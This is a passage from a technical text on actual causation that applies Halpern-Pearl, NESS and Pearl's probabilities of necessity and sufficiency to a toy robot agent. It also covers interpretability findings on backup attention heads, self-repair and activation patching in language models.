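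On a real network, testing the witness for the priority wiring takes one extra run. The engineer again removes the prediction from the recorded episode by overwriting the activations that carry P, but also writes the recorded values into the neurons that carry K, because these would otherwise respond to the missing prediction. As a check on the procedure, writing the recorded values into the K neurons without changing P should reproduce the episode exactly.

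### The same equations with a different verdict

The most awkward counterexamples to the definitions have equations like those of the priority wiring. Halpern discusses one from Hitchcock in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in a victim's coffee. An assassin then adds poison, but only because the antidote is there, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Did the antidote cause the survival?

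Under all three definitions, the antidote caused the victim to survive. If we hold the poison in place and remove the antidote, the victim dies. But calling the antidote a cause seems wrong, because it only neutralised a danger that its own presence had created.

The difficulty for the fork agent becomes clear if we write out the equations. In the episode H = 1, so the priority wiring reduces to the pair on the right:

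| Coffee | Fork agent |
|---|---|
| No poison = not antidote | K = not S |
| Survival = antidote or no poison | A = S or K |

The two cases have the same equations and actual values, and differ only in the names of their variables. Any rule that uses only the equations and values must therefore give the same answer for both. Yet it seems right to say that the planner's signal caused the turn, and wrong to say that the antidote caused the survival.

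Halpern and Hitchcock responded by adding information about normality, meaning how typical or expected a situation is. A witness counts only if it is at least as normal as what actually happened. In the coffee case, the witness is a situation in which the assassin adds poison even though there is no antidote. This contradicts the assassin's motive, so Halpern regards it as less normal than the actual situation, and the antidote no longer counts as a cause.

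The same argument could exclude the witness for the fork agent. With H = 1 and S = 0, the habit's signal should get through, but the witness requires K = 0, a combination that no ordinary scene produces. Dyrkolbotn (2017) raises this objection about Suzy and Billy in *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality*. In the model, Billy never misses an intact bottle, yet the argument that Suzy was a cause depends on a situation in which he does.

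One could reply that normality should apply to individual values. K is 0 in 95 per cent of the fork agent's scenes, so the witness holds it at its usual value, whereas poison in coffee is unusual. This gives the intuitive answer in both cases, but Halpern gives a different reason, and the verdict would depend on how often the robot meets certain scenes. An engineer who relies on normality should therefore state the standard that makes one situation more normal than another.

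The engineer can also produce the unusual combination by overwriting activations. This answers the objection that it is impossible, but the network may behave oddly in a state it never normally enters. The engineer can repeat the run using the habit neurons' values from several scenes with neither the prediction nor the habit, since K = 0 in those scenes too. If the robot still fails to turn right, the result is less likely to be an accident of one strange combination of activations.

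In a large network with thousands of activations, someone who tries enough sets may find one that changes the action for an uninteresting reason. The witness in the priority wiring is persuasive because the engineer can say what the held neurons do and has tested that claim on other scenes.

### Rival accounts

According to *Counterfactual Spaces* (2026), Halpern and Pearl's account of actual causation is the most influential, but no definition is universally accepted. Some researchers argue for using several definitions instead of searching for one. Halpern does not claim to have proved the modified definition correct, and says the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful.

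Two of the main rivals test one causal path at a time. Hitchcock's account of 2001 takes a path from the suspected cause to the event, freezes every variable off the path at its actual value, and applies the but-for test. Ned Hall discusses another, which he calls the H-account. It lets the investigator change variables off the path, provided that everything on the path keeps its actual value. The table applies them to the fork agent:

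| Account | Causes in the priority wiring | Causes in the parallel wiring |
|---|---|---|
| But-for test | neither | neither |
| Original and updated definitions | the prediction | the prediction and the habit, separately |
| Modified definition | the prediction | the prediction and the habit, as a pair |
| Hitchcock's 2001 account | the prediction | neither |
| The H-account | the prediction | the prediction and the habit, separately |

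Every account except the but-for test counts the prediction as the cause in the priority wiring, which is some reason to trust that verdict. These accounts differ on the parallel wiring. On Hitchcock's account, there is no cause there, because with the habit frozen at 1 the robot turns whatever the prediction is. He also considered a looser variant in which some variables may be frozen at values other than their actual ones.

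Halpern objects to both rival accounts. Suppose one event triggers two others, either of which is enough for the outcome. The first event is a cause, since the outcome would not have happened without it. But it is not a cause on Hitchcock's account, because when we test one path we hold the other fixed, and that other path still produces the outcome. The H-account fails when a step on the path adds up the contributions. Suppose two people vote for a measure that needs one vote, and a machine counts the votes before the measure passes. Removing one vote changes the count from 2 to 1, and the count is on the path, so neither vote is a cause on the H-account. Similarly, if the parallel robot added its two signals and compared the total with a threshold, neither the prediction nor the habit would be a cause of the turn on that account.

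Sander Beckers and Joost Vennekens start from general principles and also take timing into account. One principle, asymmetry, is that if an event caused an outcome, changing only that event should not produce a case in which its opposite caused the same outcome. They use it to argue against the Halpern-Pearl definition's treatment of a railway switch that sends a train along one of two tracks to the same station. In a model with a variable for travel on each track, the definition counts the switch as a cause of the train's arrival whichever way it is set, because the investigator can hold "did not use the other track" fixed.

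The fork agent's priority wiring passes this test. If we set P to 0 in the episode, the robot still turns right, but because of the habit. The absence of a prediction is not a cause of the turn. The railway example would be relevant if both corridors led to the same loading bay and the engineer had to explain the robot's arrival. On the Halpern-Pearl account, the prediction could then be a cause of the arrival, even though the robot would have reached the bay by either corridor.

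Dyrkolbotn doubts that asymmetry holds in general. Suppose Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison A, Julie gives him half a lethal dose of poison B, and a third person adds half a lethal dose of either A or B. Whichever poison the third person picks, it completes a lethal dose, so the choice is a cause of Bob's death either way. Dyrkolbotn is also inclined to accept that the switch is a cause, since something might have blocked the other track. That reason seems less convincing for a recorded episode where the engineer knows both corridors were clear.

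### When contributions add up

Dyrkolbotn's main argument is about the difference between a cause that contributed and one that another cause preempted. Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison, Julie gives him a whole one, and Bob dies. If Julie could have given him nothing, her action passes the but-for test, since half a dose would not have killed him. Jane's action fails it, and AC3 rules out the two actions together as a cause. Under the modified definition, Jane's action is therefore not even part of the cause, although her poison was in Bob's body when he died.

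The verdict also depends on what else Julie could have done. If her only alternative was to give half a dose, changing her action alone would not have saved Bob, so Jane becomes part of the cause. Jane also becomes part of the cause if we replace Julie with two people who each give 99 per cent of a dose. That verdict is hard to defend, because Jane's share of the poison is smaller than before.

Dyrkolbotn proposes that "preemption requires proof". An event that looks like a cause should count as one unless the model contains a separate variable, not itself a cause, whose actual value shows that something blocked it. For Billy, that variable is BH, since his rock did not hit. No such variable shows that Julie's poison blocked Jane's. The original and updated definitions make Jane a cause here, but Dyrkolbotn constructs a more complicated example in which the updated definition also breaks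 the principle.

The principle supports the earlier verdicts on the fork agent. In the priority wiring, K = 0 shows that the planner blocked the habit. The parallel wiring has no such variable, so the habit should count as a contributor, and under the modified definition it is part of the cause.

But real networks often add up signals of different strengths, which makes them more like the poisoning example. Suppose the robot turns right when its total drive reaches 1, the prediction supplies 1 and the habit supplies 0.5. Without the prediction, the total is only 0.5 and the robot doesn't turn. The modified definition therefore counts the prediction as the only cause, even though the habit's signal reached the same neurons and pushed in the same direction. If the prediction's signal could never fall below 0.5, the habit would become part of the cause, although everything that happened in the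 episode would be the same.

Halpern considers a similar case, in which one company dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. Only the first company is a cause under the modified definition. He suggests using a separate measure of responsibility or blame for the second company's role. This is reasonable, but it means the habit may have contributed to the decision even if it was not a cause. An engineer who wants to claim that the habit contributed nothing should look for a signal like K that shows it was inactive.

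### Searching larger models

For the fork agent, we can search for a witness by hand, but the search is hard in general. Under the modified definition, deciding whether a single event is a cause is NP-complete. Checking a proposed witness is quick, but all known methods for finding one can take time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

Halpern's proof shows why finding a witness is as hard as solving an arbitrary logical formula. For any formula, one can build a model in which a switch controls a row of lamps, and an alarm sounds if the switch is on and the pattern of lamps makes the formula true. Everything is initially off. Turning on the switch lights every lamp except those the investigator keeps off. The switch's being off is therefore a cause of the alarm's silence exactly when some pattern of lamps makes the formula true.

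If a cause can consist of several events, the investigator must also show that no smaller part of it would pass the test. This puts the problem in a harder class, D₁ᴾ, which combines the two tasks. Checking a cause is harder still under the earlier definitions, because every candidate witness needs a further check over many subsets of variables. The problem is Σ₂ᴾ-complete under the original definition and D₂ᴾ-complete under the updated one.

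Normality adds another difficulty, because somebody has to decide which situations are normal. Chuck, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tried to learn this from data in *Automated Discovery of Functional Actual Causes in Complex Environments*. In one of their examples, a robot pushes a block from position 50 to position 52, while an obstacle sits behind it at position 20. Under the usual definitions, the obstacle's position is a cause of the block's movement, because an obstacle at position 51 would have stopped the block. By the same reasoning, every object in a room full of objects is a cause of the movement.

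Their definition divides all possible states into regions according to which variables the outcome depends on there. Where the block has a clear path, its final position depends only on the robot, so the obstacle is not a cause. If the obstacle is close in front of the block, the final position depends on both the robot and the obstacle. The division must also minimize the sum, over all regions, of the number of states in each region times the number of variables that matter there. They call the causes that remain functional actual causes.

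To find actual causes, the researchers trained two neural networks together. One selects the variables that matter in a given state and is penalised for selecting many. The other predicts the outcome from the selected variables. In a two-dimensional pushing task, the method misidentified causes 13 per cent of the time, compared with 22 to 41 per cent for three existing methods. In a simplified version of the video game Breakout, its error rate was 3.6 per cent, compared with 10 to 35 per cent. Without tuning, it sometimes selected all of the variables or none. The experiments tested which objects affected each other, not which signals inside an agent produced its action.

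In *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025) described the search for the most economical division as intractable. They replaced it with a simpler test of whether the target object would have moved differently if the other object had not been there. This test helped robots learn up to four times as efficiently in some tasks. But it is close to the but-for test and shares its weakness. If two obstacles side by side both stop a block, removing either leaves the other in place, so by this test neither affected the block.

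Reyd and colleagues try to speed up the search for causes under the Halpern-Pearl definition. They build up candidate causes step by step and keep only the most promising ones. Their method needs a way to test whether an intervention prevents the event, such as a simulator, and a score for how close each intervention comes to preventing it. For the robot, the engineer could rerun the network as the test and use how strongly it favors turning right as the score. The method handles variables with more than two values and systems with randomness, but it is approximate and can miss causes.

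Strobel and colleagues compute the exact causes of a neural network's prediction when the inputs are all 0 or 1 and depend on one another through known equations. In each candidate explanation, a variable can be part of the cause, held at its actual value, or left to follow its equation. With 28 variables, there are 3²⁸, or about 23 trillion, combinations. Their algorithm calculates limits on the network's output for whole groups of combinations at once and discards a group if no combination in it could change the prediction. It found every minimal cause in models with up to 28 variables within three minutes per case. At 30 variables, it finished in two thirds of cases.

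In 68.7 per cent of the test cases, the prediction had more than one minimal cause. Finding one cause therefore doesn't rule out others. An engineer who has shown that the robot's prediction was a cause still has to test separately whether the habit was also a cause.

A modern network has far more than 30 activations, so nobody can search them exhaustively. The priority account of the fork agent has only four variables besides the action, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations. The engineer can search this short model for a witness, then make the corresponding intervention on the network using the recorded episode. If the network responds differently from the short model, either the account or its alignment with the neurons is wrong for this episode, and the engineer can't yet say whether the prediction was an actual cause.

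## Backup and duplicate routes in real networks

The engineer knew to hold signal K fixed because the fork agent's equations were given. Nobody has such equations for a trained network, so researchers usually discover a backup when they remove a part that looks essential and the output hardly changes.

### Attention heads that take over

An early example comes from *Interpretability in the Wild*, in which Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how GPT-2 small completes sentences where one of two named people gives something to the other. In one example, Mary and John have gone to a store, and the text breaks off after "John gave a drink to", so the right answer is "Mary". They measured the gap between the two names' logits, the scores a model gives to possible next words before turning them into probabilities. The average gap was 3.56, which makes the right name about 35 times as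 likely as the other.

Three attention heads, which the researchers called Name Mover Heads, find "Mary" in the sentence and copy it to the output. The researchers removed all three by replacing their outputs with averages over sentences that had the same grammar but unrelated names, and the gap fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads now had a strong direct effect on the answer, and the researchers labelled eight of them Backup Name Mover Heads.

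By the but-for test, the Name Mover Heads would hardly count as causes of the answer. If the backups were idle until those heads were removed, this is preemption, as in the priority wiring. But four of the eight backups already behaved much like Name Mover Heads in the intact model. They may have contributed to the original answer, which would make them more like the habit in the parallel wiring.

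Wang and colleagues suspected that backups result from dropout, a training technique that randomly switches off parts of a network. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found the same behaviour in a 7-billion-parameter model trained without dropout. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and removed one layer of attention heads at a time. In one example, removing layer 18 made layer 20 contribute more to the answer. When they removed a layer in the middle of the network, changes in later layers made up for about 70 per cent of the drop in the answer's logit.

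To detect this, the researchers compared two measurements. In this kind of network, each part adds its output to a running total, and the network reads its answer from the final total. One can therefore change a part and either freeze the others or let them respond:

- Direct effect = change in the answer's logit when every other part keeps its recorded value.
- Total effect = change in the answer's logit when everything downstream recomputes.
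- Self-repair = total effect − direct effect.

In an example from *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024), a head adds 0.5 to the correct word's logit, but removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2. Self-repair is then −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

The direct effect resembles a Halpern-Pearl witness, since both hold other variables at their actual values. McGrath and colleagues suggest using Halpern's work on actual causality to decide whether to credit the original layer or the parts that compensate for it. But the direct effect is too strict for this purpose because it also freezes the later steps of the route under test. In the fork agent's priority wiring, the robot still turns right if the engineer removes the prediction while holding both S and K at their recorded values, so the engineer has to hold only K and let S respond.

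Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models while the models processed ordinary text. For many heads in later layers, the models showed self-repair, but the amount varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes the repair was larger than the loss, so the model did better without the head. An average such as 70 per cent is therefore weak evidence of whether a backup took over in any one run.

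### Repair without a backup

Removing a head can have a small total effect even when no other part takes over its job. Suppose an early part adds 1 to the answer's logit and a later part subtracts 0.7 in response. Removing the early part also removes the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. McGrath and colleagues call the subtraction erasure, and their 70 per cent figure includes the effect of reduced erasure. By layer 23 of 32, nearly all the compensation came from reduced erasure.

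Some repair is a side effect of how networks scale their activations. Before producing an answer, the network divides the running total of its components' contributions by a measure of that total's size. Removing a head usually makes the total smaller, so the division leaves the other contributions larger than before. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this offsets around 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average, though they treat the figure as rough. They first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but now think that many cases could be by-products of putting the network into a state that no input produces.

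To establish preemption, an engineer needs to find a part that supplies the missing signal only after the removal. It also helps to find what suppressed that part before. Rushing and Nanda found some evidence of such suppression in the name-copying heads. When they gave the backup heads, which sit in later layers, the activations that the Name Mover Heads read, the backup heads began copying names. This suggests that something between the two groups normally indicates that the name has already been copied, much as S suppresses K in the fork agent. The backup heads also copied names in other kinds of text without any intervention, so "backup" describes their role in one task and not a permanent function.

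### What removing one part at a time misses

Many methods for finding circuits remove one component at a time and keep those whose removal changes the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) argues that these methods systematically miss redundant causes. If either of two active neurons is enough to push a third close to its maximum, removing just one changes little, so the search discards both. In the parallel wiring, it would discard both the prediction and the habit.

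Mueller treats the backup heads and the Hydra effect as preemption, and expects single removals to find the original cause but miss its backup. This is right when the repair is incomplete, because removing the original cause still leaves some loss. In the priority wiring, the repair is complete, so removing the prediction doesn't change the action, and single removals miss the original cause too.

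Mueller's other argument concerns chains of dependence. In an example from Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who ducks and survives. The survival depends on the ducking, and the ducking depends on the boulder, but the survival doesn't depend on the boulder. The priority wiring has the same pattern in scenes where only the habit is present:

- The turn depends on K, because the robot wouldn't turn right if K were 0.
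- K depends on S, because the planner's signal would silence it.
- The turn does not depend on S, because the planner's signal would itself produce a right turn.

So even if an engineer confirms every link from an early activation to the action, the early activation may have made no difference to the action. Dependence does pass along a chain of three variables if the middle one lies on every path between the other two and the first can set the middle one to any of its values. Mueller thinks single neurons and attention heads will rarely meet these conditions, because so many paths run in parallel.

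Ignoring every part without an effect on the final output can hide how an intermediate part became active. Mueller and others had earlier found a circuit in Pythia 70M, a small language model, that included a feature for continuing a sequence, but nothing in the circuit led to that feature. Mueller repeated the search with the feature's own activation as the outcome and found earlier features that detect particular numbers, lists of numbers and increasing sequences. A similar search could show how the robot's prediction arose, but the engineer would still have to test whether the prediction caused the turn.

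Mueller wrote in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several parts of a model often promote the same answer, but their contributions usually add up, so removing any one of them has a measurable effect.

### Patching in both directions

Removing a part tests whether the network needed it. A different experiment tests whether the part is enough. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, start with a clean input that produces the behaviour and a corrupted one that doesn't:

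- Noising puts corrupted values into the clean run. If the behaviour stops, the part was needed.
- Denoising puts clean values into the corrupted run. If the behaviour appears, the part was enough, given everything else in that run.

Suppose C is on in the clean run and off in the corrupted one, and two parts, A and B, feed into it. Patching A and B one at a time gives these results:

| How A and B combine | Noising | Denoising |
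|---|---|---|
| C = A and B | Finds both, since losing either turns C off | Finds neither, since restoring one leaves the other missing |
| C = A or B | Finds neither, since the other keeps C on | Finds both, since restoring either turns C on |

A researcher who only removes parts will therefore miss duplicates, and one who only restores parts will miss parts that have to work together. A compact circuit seldom passes both the removal test and the restoration test. A circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of behavioural variance, according to the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026). Redundant routes are one reason circuits don't explain the rest.

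For the fork agent, the clean run can be the episode, and the corrupted run can be a scene with neither the prediction nor the habit. If the engineer patches P and H, both wirings behave like an OR gate. Restoring the habit alone makes the robot turn right even in the priority wiring, where the habit did nothing in the episode. Denoising an input can therefore show that a route can produce the action without showing that it did so in the episode. Neither result is a probability of necessity or sufficiency, because those probabilities concern more than one pair of runs.

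The engineer learns more by copying the signal that each route actually sent towards the action into the corrupted run. In the priority wiring, S was 1 in the episode, so copying it produces a right turn. K was 0, so copying it changes nothing. In the parallel wiring, the habit's signal was 1, and copying it alone produces a right turn. A preempted backup fails this test because it sent no signal in the episode.

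### AND, OR and ADDER gates

In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) used noising to find one circuit in GPT-2 small and denoising to find another, then compared the two to sort the connections. Connections found only by noising belong to AND gates, and those found only by denoising belong to OR gates. Connections found by both methods belong to ADDER gates, where contributions add up. In a toy network, for example, two heads send signals of 1 and 1.5, so the receiving part gets 2.5 when both are present and less when either is missing.

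To check the sorting, they removed one or two connections into the same part and measured how far the model's predictions moved. They did this 30 times for each receiving part, using the task with Mary and John. In AND gates, removing one connection did about as much damage as removing two. In OR gates, removing one had little effect. In ADDER gates, removing two was much worse than removing one.

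The OR connections nearly always came from heads that Wang and colleagues had identified as doing the same job. For instance, several heads that help locate the repeated name feed the same later head. AND connections tended to come from heads with different jobs. The three Name Mover Heads contribute to the final answer through an ADDER gate. Across the tasks tested, ADDER gates affected the output most.

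These results bear on whether overdetermination occurs, because Chen and colleagues cut connections instead of removing whole parts. In the priority wiring, cutting only the connection from S to the action stops the robot from turning right, because S still silences K. In the parallel wiring, cutting the connection from P to the action leaves the habit's signal in place, so the robot still turns. If cutting one connection in a real network has little effect, the remaining connections were probably already carrying enough signal, which points to overdetermination rather than preemption.

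Mueller's remark therefore looks out of date for GPT-2 small, at least for steps inside a computation. The evidence comes from averages over many sentences, so it doesn't show that duplicates were active in any particular sentence. The sorting also mislabels some ADDER connections if one search keeps many more connections than the other, so Chen and colleagues kept the two circuits the same size.

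Evidence from larger models is harder to interpret. Makou and colleagues cite earlier work that documents interchangeable parallel circuits in Llama-2 7B, but two circuits can be interchangeable without both being active at once. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) examines individual answers from models that read both pictures and text, in cases where a picture conflicts with the model's prior knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing a group of 21 heads changed many answers, but 85.5 per cent of those answers stayed the same when any one of the heads was removed alone. The figure for PaliGemma 3B was 35.3 per cent.

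This redundancy may not be strict overdetermination, in which each cause is enough alone. Removing one head still reduced the model's preference for its answer by 0.2 to 1.7 logits. The heads were more like voters in an election won by a comfortable majority, where no single vote decides the result.

The type of gate can also depend on the outcome being explained. Suppose two routes send signals of 1 and 1.5 towards a right turn. If the engineer measures the total drive, the routes form an ADDER gate. If the engineer measures whether the robot turns, the gate depends on the threshold. When the robot turns at a total of 1, either route is enough and they form an OR gate. When it turns only at a total of 2, both are needed and they form an AND gate. Heimersheim and Nanda recommend continuous measures for exploring a network, since yes-or-no measures hide partial contributions. An engineer investigating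 one turn should record both the drive, which shows the routes' contributions, and the action, which is what needs explaining.

The combined effect of several removals is also informative, but it is easy to interpret backwards. When two parts are duplicates, removing either does little damage and removing both does a lot, so the joint damage exceeds the sum of the separate damages. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) reports this pattern for blocks of units in a language model, where removing one unit changed predictions negligibly. It recommends testing a feature by removing it simultaneously from all the units that carry it.

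*Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy* (2026) found the opposite pattern in Geneformer, a model of gene activity. Removing two related features together had 74 per cent of the effect expected from removing each separately, and removing three had 59 per cent. The paper interprets this shortfall as redundancy, but an AND gate also produces one, because once one input is missing, removing the other has no further effect. The features may well carry overlapping information, but these figures don't show that one could substitute for another.

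### Patches that wake an idle route

A patch can also make an unused route look like the cause. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) describes a case from Makelov and colleagues (2024) that involved patching along a direction, meaning a fixed combination of activations. The direction mixed a component that varied with the concept of interest but had no connection to the output with another that could affect the output but was normally dormant. Patching moved the signal from the first component into the second, which changed the answer through a route the model had not been using.

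A small calculation shows how this happens. Suppose the robot's network contains two activations, (c, d). Activation c is 1 when the left corridor is blocked, but nothing downstream uses it. Activation d is 0 in every ordinary scene, but the robot would turn right if d rose above 0.4. The robot's real predictions affect its action through a different part of the network.

- Source scene, left corridor blocked: (1, 0)
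- Base scene, left corridor clear: (0, 0)
- Base scene after swapping along the diagonal between c and d: (0.5, 0.5)

The swap transfers only the part of (1, 0) that lies along the diagonal, which weights c and d equally. So d rises to 0.5, although it was 0 in both scenes, and the robot turns right. An engineer could easily conclude that the diagonal carries the prediction the robot uses. A search for whichever direction gives the expected action, such as distributed alignment search, could therefore select the diagonal.

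Copying both activations in full exposes the mistake, because the base scene then has (1, 0) and the robot doesn't turn. A partial swap is suspicious if it has an effect that the full swap lacks. The engineer can also check whether any activation is outside its usual range in ordinary scenes.

Mueller's remedy for missed causes is to remove parts when they are active and switch them on when they are inactive, and to count a part as causal if either changes the behaviour. This is sensible for mapping everything a network can do, but it carries a similar risk in a single case. In the fork episode, it would count the habit as a cause under both wirings.

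### Testing for a suspected backup

Suppose the engineer removes the robot's prediction from a recorded episode, the robot still turns right, and the habit neurons look like a possible backup. The following order separates the likely explanations:

1. **Remove the first route.** Overwrite the prediction with values from several scenes that lack it. Zeros are a poor choice because they disturb the network's scaling more. Record the action and how strongly the network favours it.
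2. **Watch the second.** Compare the signal that the habit neurons send towards the action with the one in the original recording. If it was absent and has now appeared, they are probably a backup. If it was there all along, they are a duplicate.
3. **Hold the second at its recorded value.** Remove the prediction again, but write the original values into the habit neurons. If the robot no longer turns right, the prediction was an actual cause and the habit was a preempted backup.

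If the robot still turns right at the third step, there may be another backup, or the habit may have been active from the start. The engineer can tell which by removing both routes. If the robot then stops turning right, the two were duplicates, and if it still turns, the engineer has to look for another route.

The third step needs a control. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that removing any set of components reduces a network's capacity, and compares the damage with that from removing a control set. The engineer can remove the prediction while holding a similar number of unrelated neurons at their recorded values. The robot should still turn right. The engineer should also repeat the third step with the network's scaling factors frozen, to rule out the scaling effect that Rushing and Nanda found.

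If we already suspect a particular component, all this takes a few runs for each replacement scene. Otherwise, the number of combinations to test quickly becomes unmanageable. GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, which make 10,296 pairs. Even the 26 heads in the circuit that Wang and colleagues found have about 67 million subsets. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) tests every subset, but only within a chosen group of neurons.

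One shortcut for finding a backup is to remove the whole circuit and search again. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) did this for circuits that handle the difference between living and non-living things. In all four models, the second search recovered almost none of the behaviour, so we can't assume that a circuit has a backup. According to the paper, a backup could still exist if it were spread over many connections or appeared only on other kinds of text.

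Faster methods estimate the importance of every connection from gradients, which measure how the output responds to small changes. Barez and colleagues note that one such method needs only two forward passes and one backward pass, whereas testing connections individually takes a forward pass for each. But when this method works by noising, it misses duplicates because it estimates the effect of each connection with all the others in place. Chen and colleagues found that it recovers no OR connections in this case.

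Mueller suggests greedy search as a reasonable compromise. To look for a witness, the engineer would remove the prediction and try holding each remaining part at its recorded value, one at a time. The engineer would keep holding the part that weakened the preference for turning right the most when held, then try the others again. Finding up to eight parts among 144 heads this way takes at most 1,152 runs.

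Wang and colleagues used greedy search for a related purpose, to test whether their circuit and the full model would respond alike when they removed the same heads from both. Removing random sets of heads or whole classes of heads revealed only small differences, but greedy search found sets for which the difference reached 3.09, or 87 per cent of the original gap between the names. Those sets mixed heads of different kinds, and the researchers could not say what most of them had in common. If a search for a witness returned such a set, the engineer would have to find out what those heads do before relying on it.

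Greedy search can also stall when two backups are each enough to turn the robot right, because holding one leaves the other free to produce the same action. The engineer may still see the preference for turning right weaken, or may have to try holding backups in pairs.

The order of testing also matters. Suppose a search permanently discards any part whose removal leaves the action unchanged. In the parallel wiring, if the search tests the prediction first, it discards the prediction, because the habit still produces the action. The action now depends on the habit, so the search keeps the habit and reports it as the only cause. If the search tests the habit first, it reports only the prediction. An engineer using such a search should run it in several orders and treat any part that survives in only some of them as a possible duplicate.

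## Necessary, sufficient, or both

When an engineer says that the robot turned right because it predicted a blocked left corridor, "because" can mean that the robot would not have turned without the prediction, that the prediction was enough to make it turn, or both. Patching can test either reading on a single run. Judea Pearl defined a probability for each reading that describes how often it holds across many runs.

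### Three probabilities

Write A₁ for what the robot would do if someone set P to 1, and A₀ for what it would do if someone set P to 0. For the prediction and the right turn, Pearl's definitions are then:

- Probability of necessity (PN) = Pr(A₀ = 0 | P = 1, A = 1). Among scenes with both the prediction and the turn, this is the share in which removing the prediction would have prevented the turn.
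- Probability of sufficiency (PS) = Pr(A₁ = 1 | P = 0, A = 0). Among scenes with neither, this is the share in which adding the prediction would have produced the turn.
- Probability of necessity and sufficiency (PNS) = Pr(A₁ = 1 and A₀ = 0). Among all scenes, this is the share in which the robot would turn with the prediction and not without it.

In the parallel wiring, setting P to 1 always produces a right turn, and setting it to 0 leaves the action to the habit. The prediction is therefore necessary whenever the habit is absent, so PN is 0.9. PS is 1, because the prediction is always enough. PNS is the probability that the habit is absent in any scene, which is again 0.9. Pearl proved an identity that serves as a check:

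- PNS = Pr(P = 1, A = 1) × PN + Pr(P = 0, A = 0) × PS = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.45 × 1 = 0.9

The same calculation for the habit gives 0.5, 1 and 0.5. The habit is as sufficient as the prediction but necessary less often, because the prediction is present in half of all scenes. The priority wiring gives the same figures, because its action depends on P and H in the same way.

In the episode under investigation, the habit would have produced the turn anyway, so the probability of necessity is 0. This doesn't contradict the figure of 0.9, which is an average over many scenes. Urbaniak and colleagues call the average the population-level reading. Their individual-level reading also accounts for the other known facts about the case.

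Conditioning on those facts can leave PS undefined. For the episode, PS would have to be calculated over scenes with the habit but no prediction and no right turn, and no such scenes exist. To find out whether the prediction was enough in the episode, the engineer must instead ask whether it would have produced the turn regardless of the habit.

### A necessary part of something sufficient

An older account of causation combines necessity and sufficiency differently. The philosopher J. L. Mackie proposed one version in 1965 and the legal scholar Richard Wright another in 1985, both drawing on H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré's work on causation in the law. *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (Beckers, 2020) quotes Wright's wording. Roughly, a condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of existing conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient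 without that condition. This is the NESS test, short for "necessary element of a sufficient set". A condition can pass the test even if the outcome would have happened without it.

Beckers treats an equation of the form "this or that" as two causal laws. In the parallel wiring, A = P or H therefore contains one law by which the prediction produces a right turn and another by which the habit does. The prediction forms a sufficient set by itself, and removing it leaves the set empty, so it passes the test and is a cause. The habit is a cause for the same reason. Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, only the pair is a cause.

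The priority wiring is harder because the verdict depends on what "sufficient" means. *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* (2008) objects that the NESS test looks formal but doesn't define the term. Beckers (2021), in *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation*, gives six definitions and shows that the choice between them matters.

Under one of the weaker definitions, an event is sufficient if bringing it about produces the outcome in every context while the rest of the model runs as usual. The habit meets this definition in the priority wiring, since when H is 1 the robot turns right with or without the prediction. When H is 0, the turn is no longer guaranteed. This definition would therefore count the habit as a cause, even though the planner had blocked it. Beckers rejects the definition because it also wrongly counts Billy's throw as a cause in the rock-throwing story.

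His preferred version requires a chain of events in which each step guarantees the next, whatever values the variables outside the chain take. The cause must also be necessary for the chain: with some other value of the cause, neither the chain nor any part of it would guarantee the outcome. For the priority wiring, this works as follows:

1. P = 1 guarantees S = 1, and S = 1 guarantees A = 1, whatever H and K are.
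2. If P were 0, S would be 0 and the action would depend on K, which is outside the chain. The prediction is therefore a cause.
3. The habit could produce the turn only through K = 1, and K was 0. Adding S = 1 to the set makes it sufficient, but it would then be sufficient with H = 0 too. The habit is therefore not a cause.

Beckers combined his six definitions of sufficiency with two readings of "necessary" to get twelve definitions of actual causation. One of them is equivalent to the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, but none matches the original or updated Halpern-Pearl definitions.

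Beckers's preferred definition and the modified definition differ on an example by Rosenberg and Glymour. A gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in a murder, and they all shoot the victim at the same moment. Any one shot would have been fatal. Under the modified definition, only the leader caused the death, because without him nobody would have fired. Beckers's definition also counts the other members as causes.

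A network has this structure whenever one signal feeds two routes. Suppose the habit neurons in the parallel wiring copied the prediction, so that H = P. Removing the prediction would then prevent the turn, and under the modified definition the prediction would be the only cause. But the habit neurons' signal was also enough to turn the robot. Beckers's answer is more useful to an engineer who wants to know which signals produced the turn, while the modified definition identifies the single change that would have prevented it.

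Some causes under the preferred definition can't be confirmed by experiment, because no intervention would reveal them. We can adapt an abstract example from Beckers to the robot. Suppose a working planner sends code 1 when it predicts a blocked corridor and otherwise sends code 2 or 3, depending on the lighting. All three codes turn the robot right. Only a planner that is switched off sends code 0, which doesn't. With the planner on, the prediction guarantees code 1, but its absence guarantees no particular code. The definition therefore counts the prediction as a cause, although the robot turns right in every rerun that removes it, whatever else the engineer holds fixed. Beckers finds it plausible either to call the prediction a cause or not to. An engineer who has to defend a finding with reruns would do better to use the Halpern-Pearl test.

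### Degrees of responsibility

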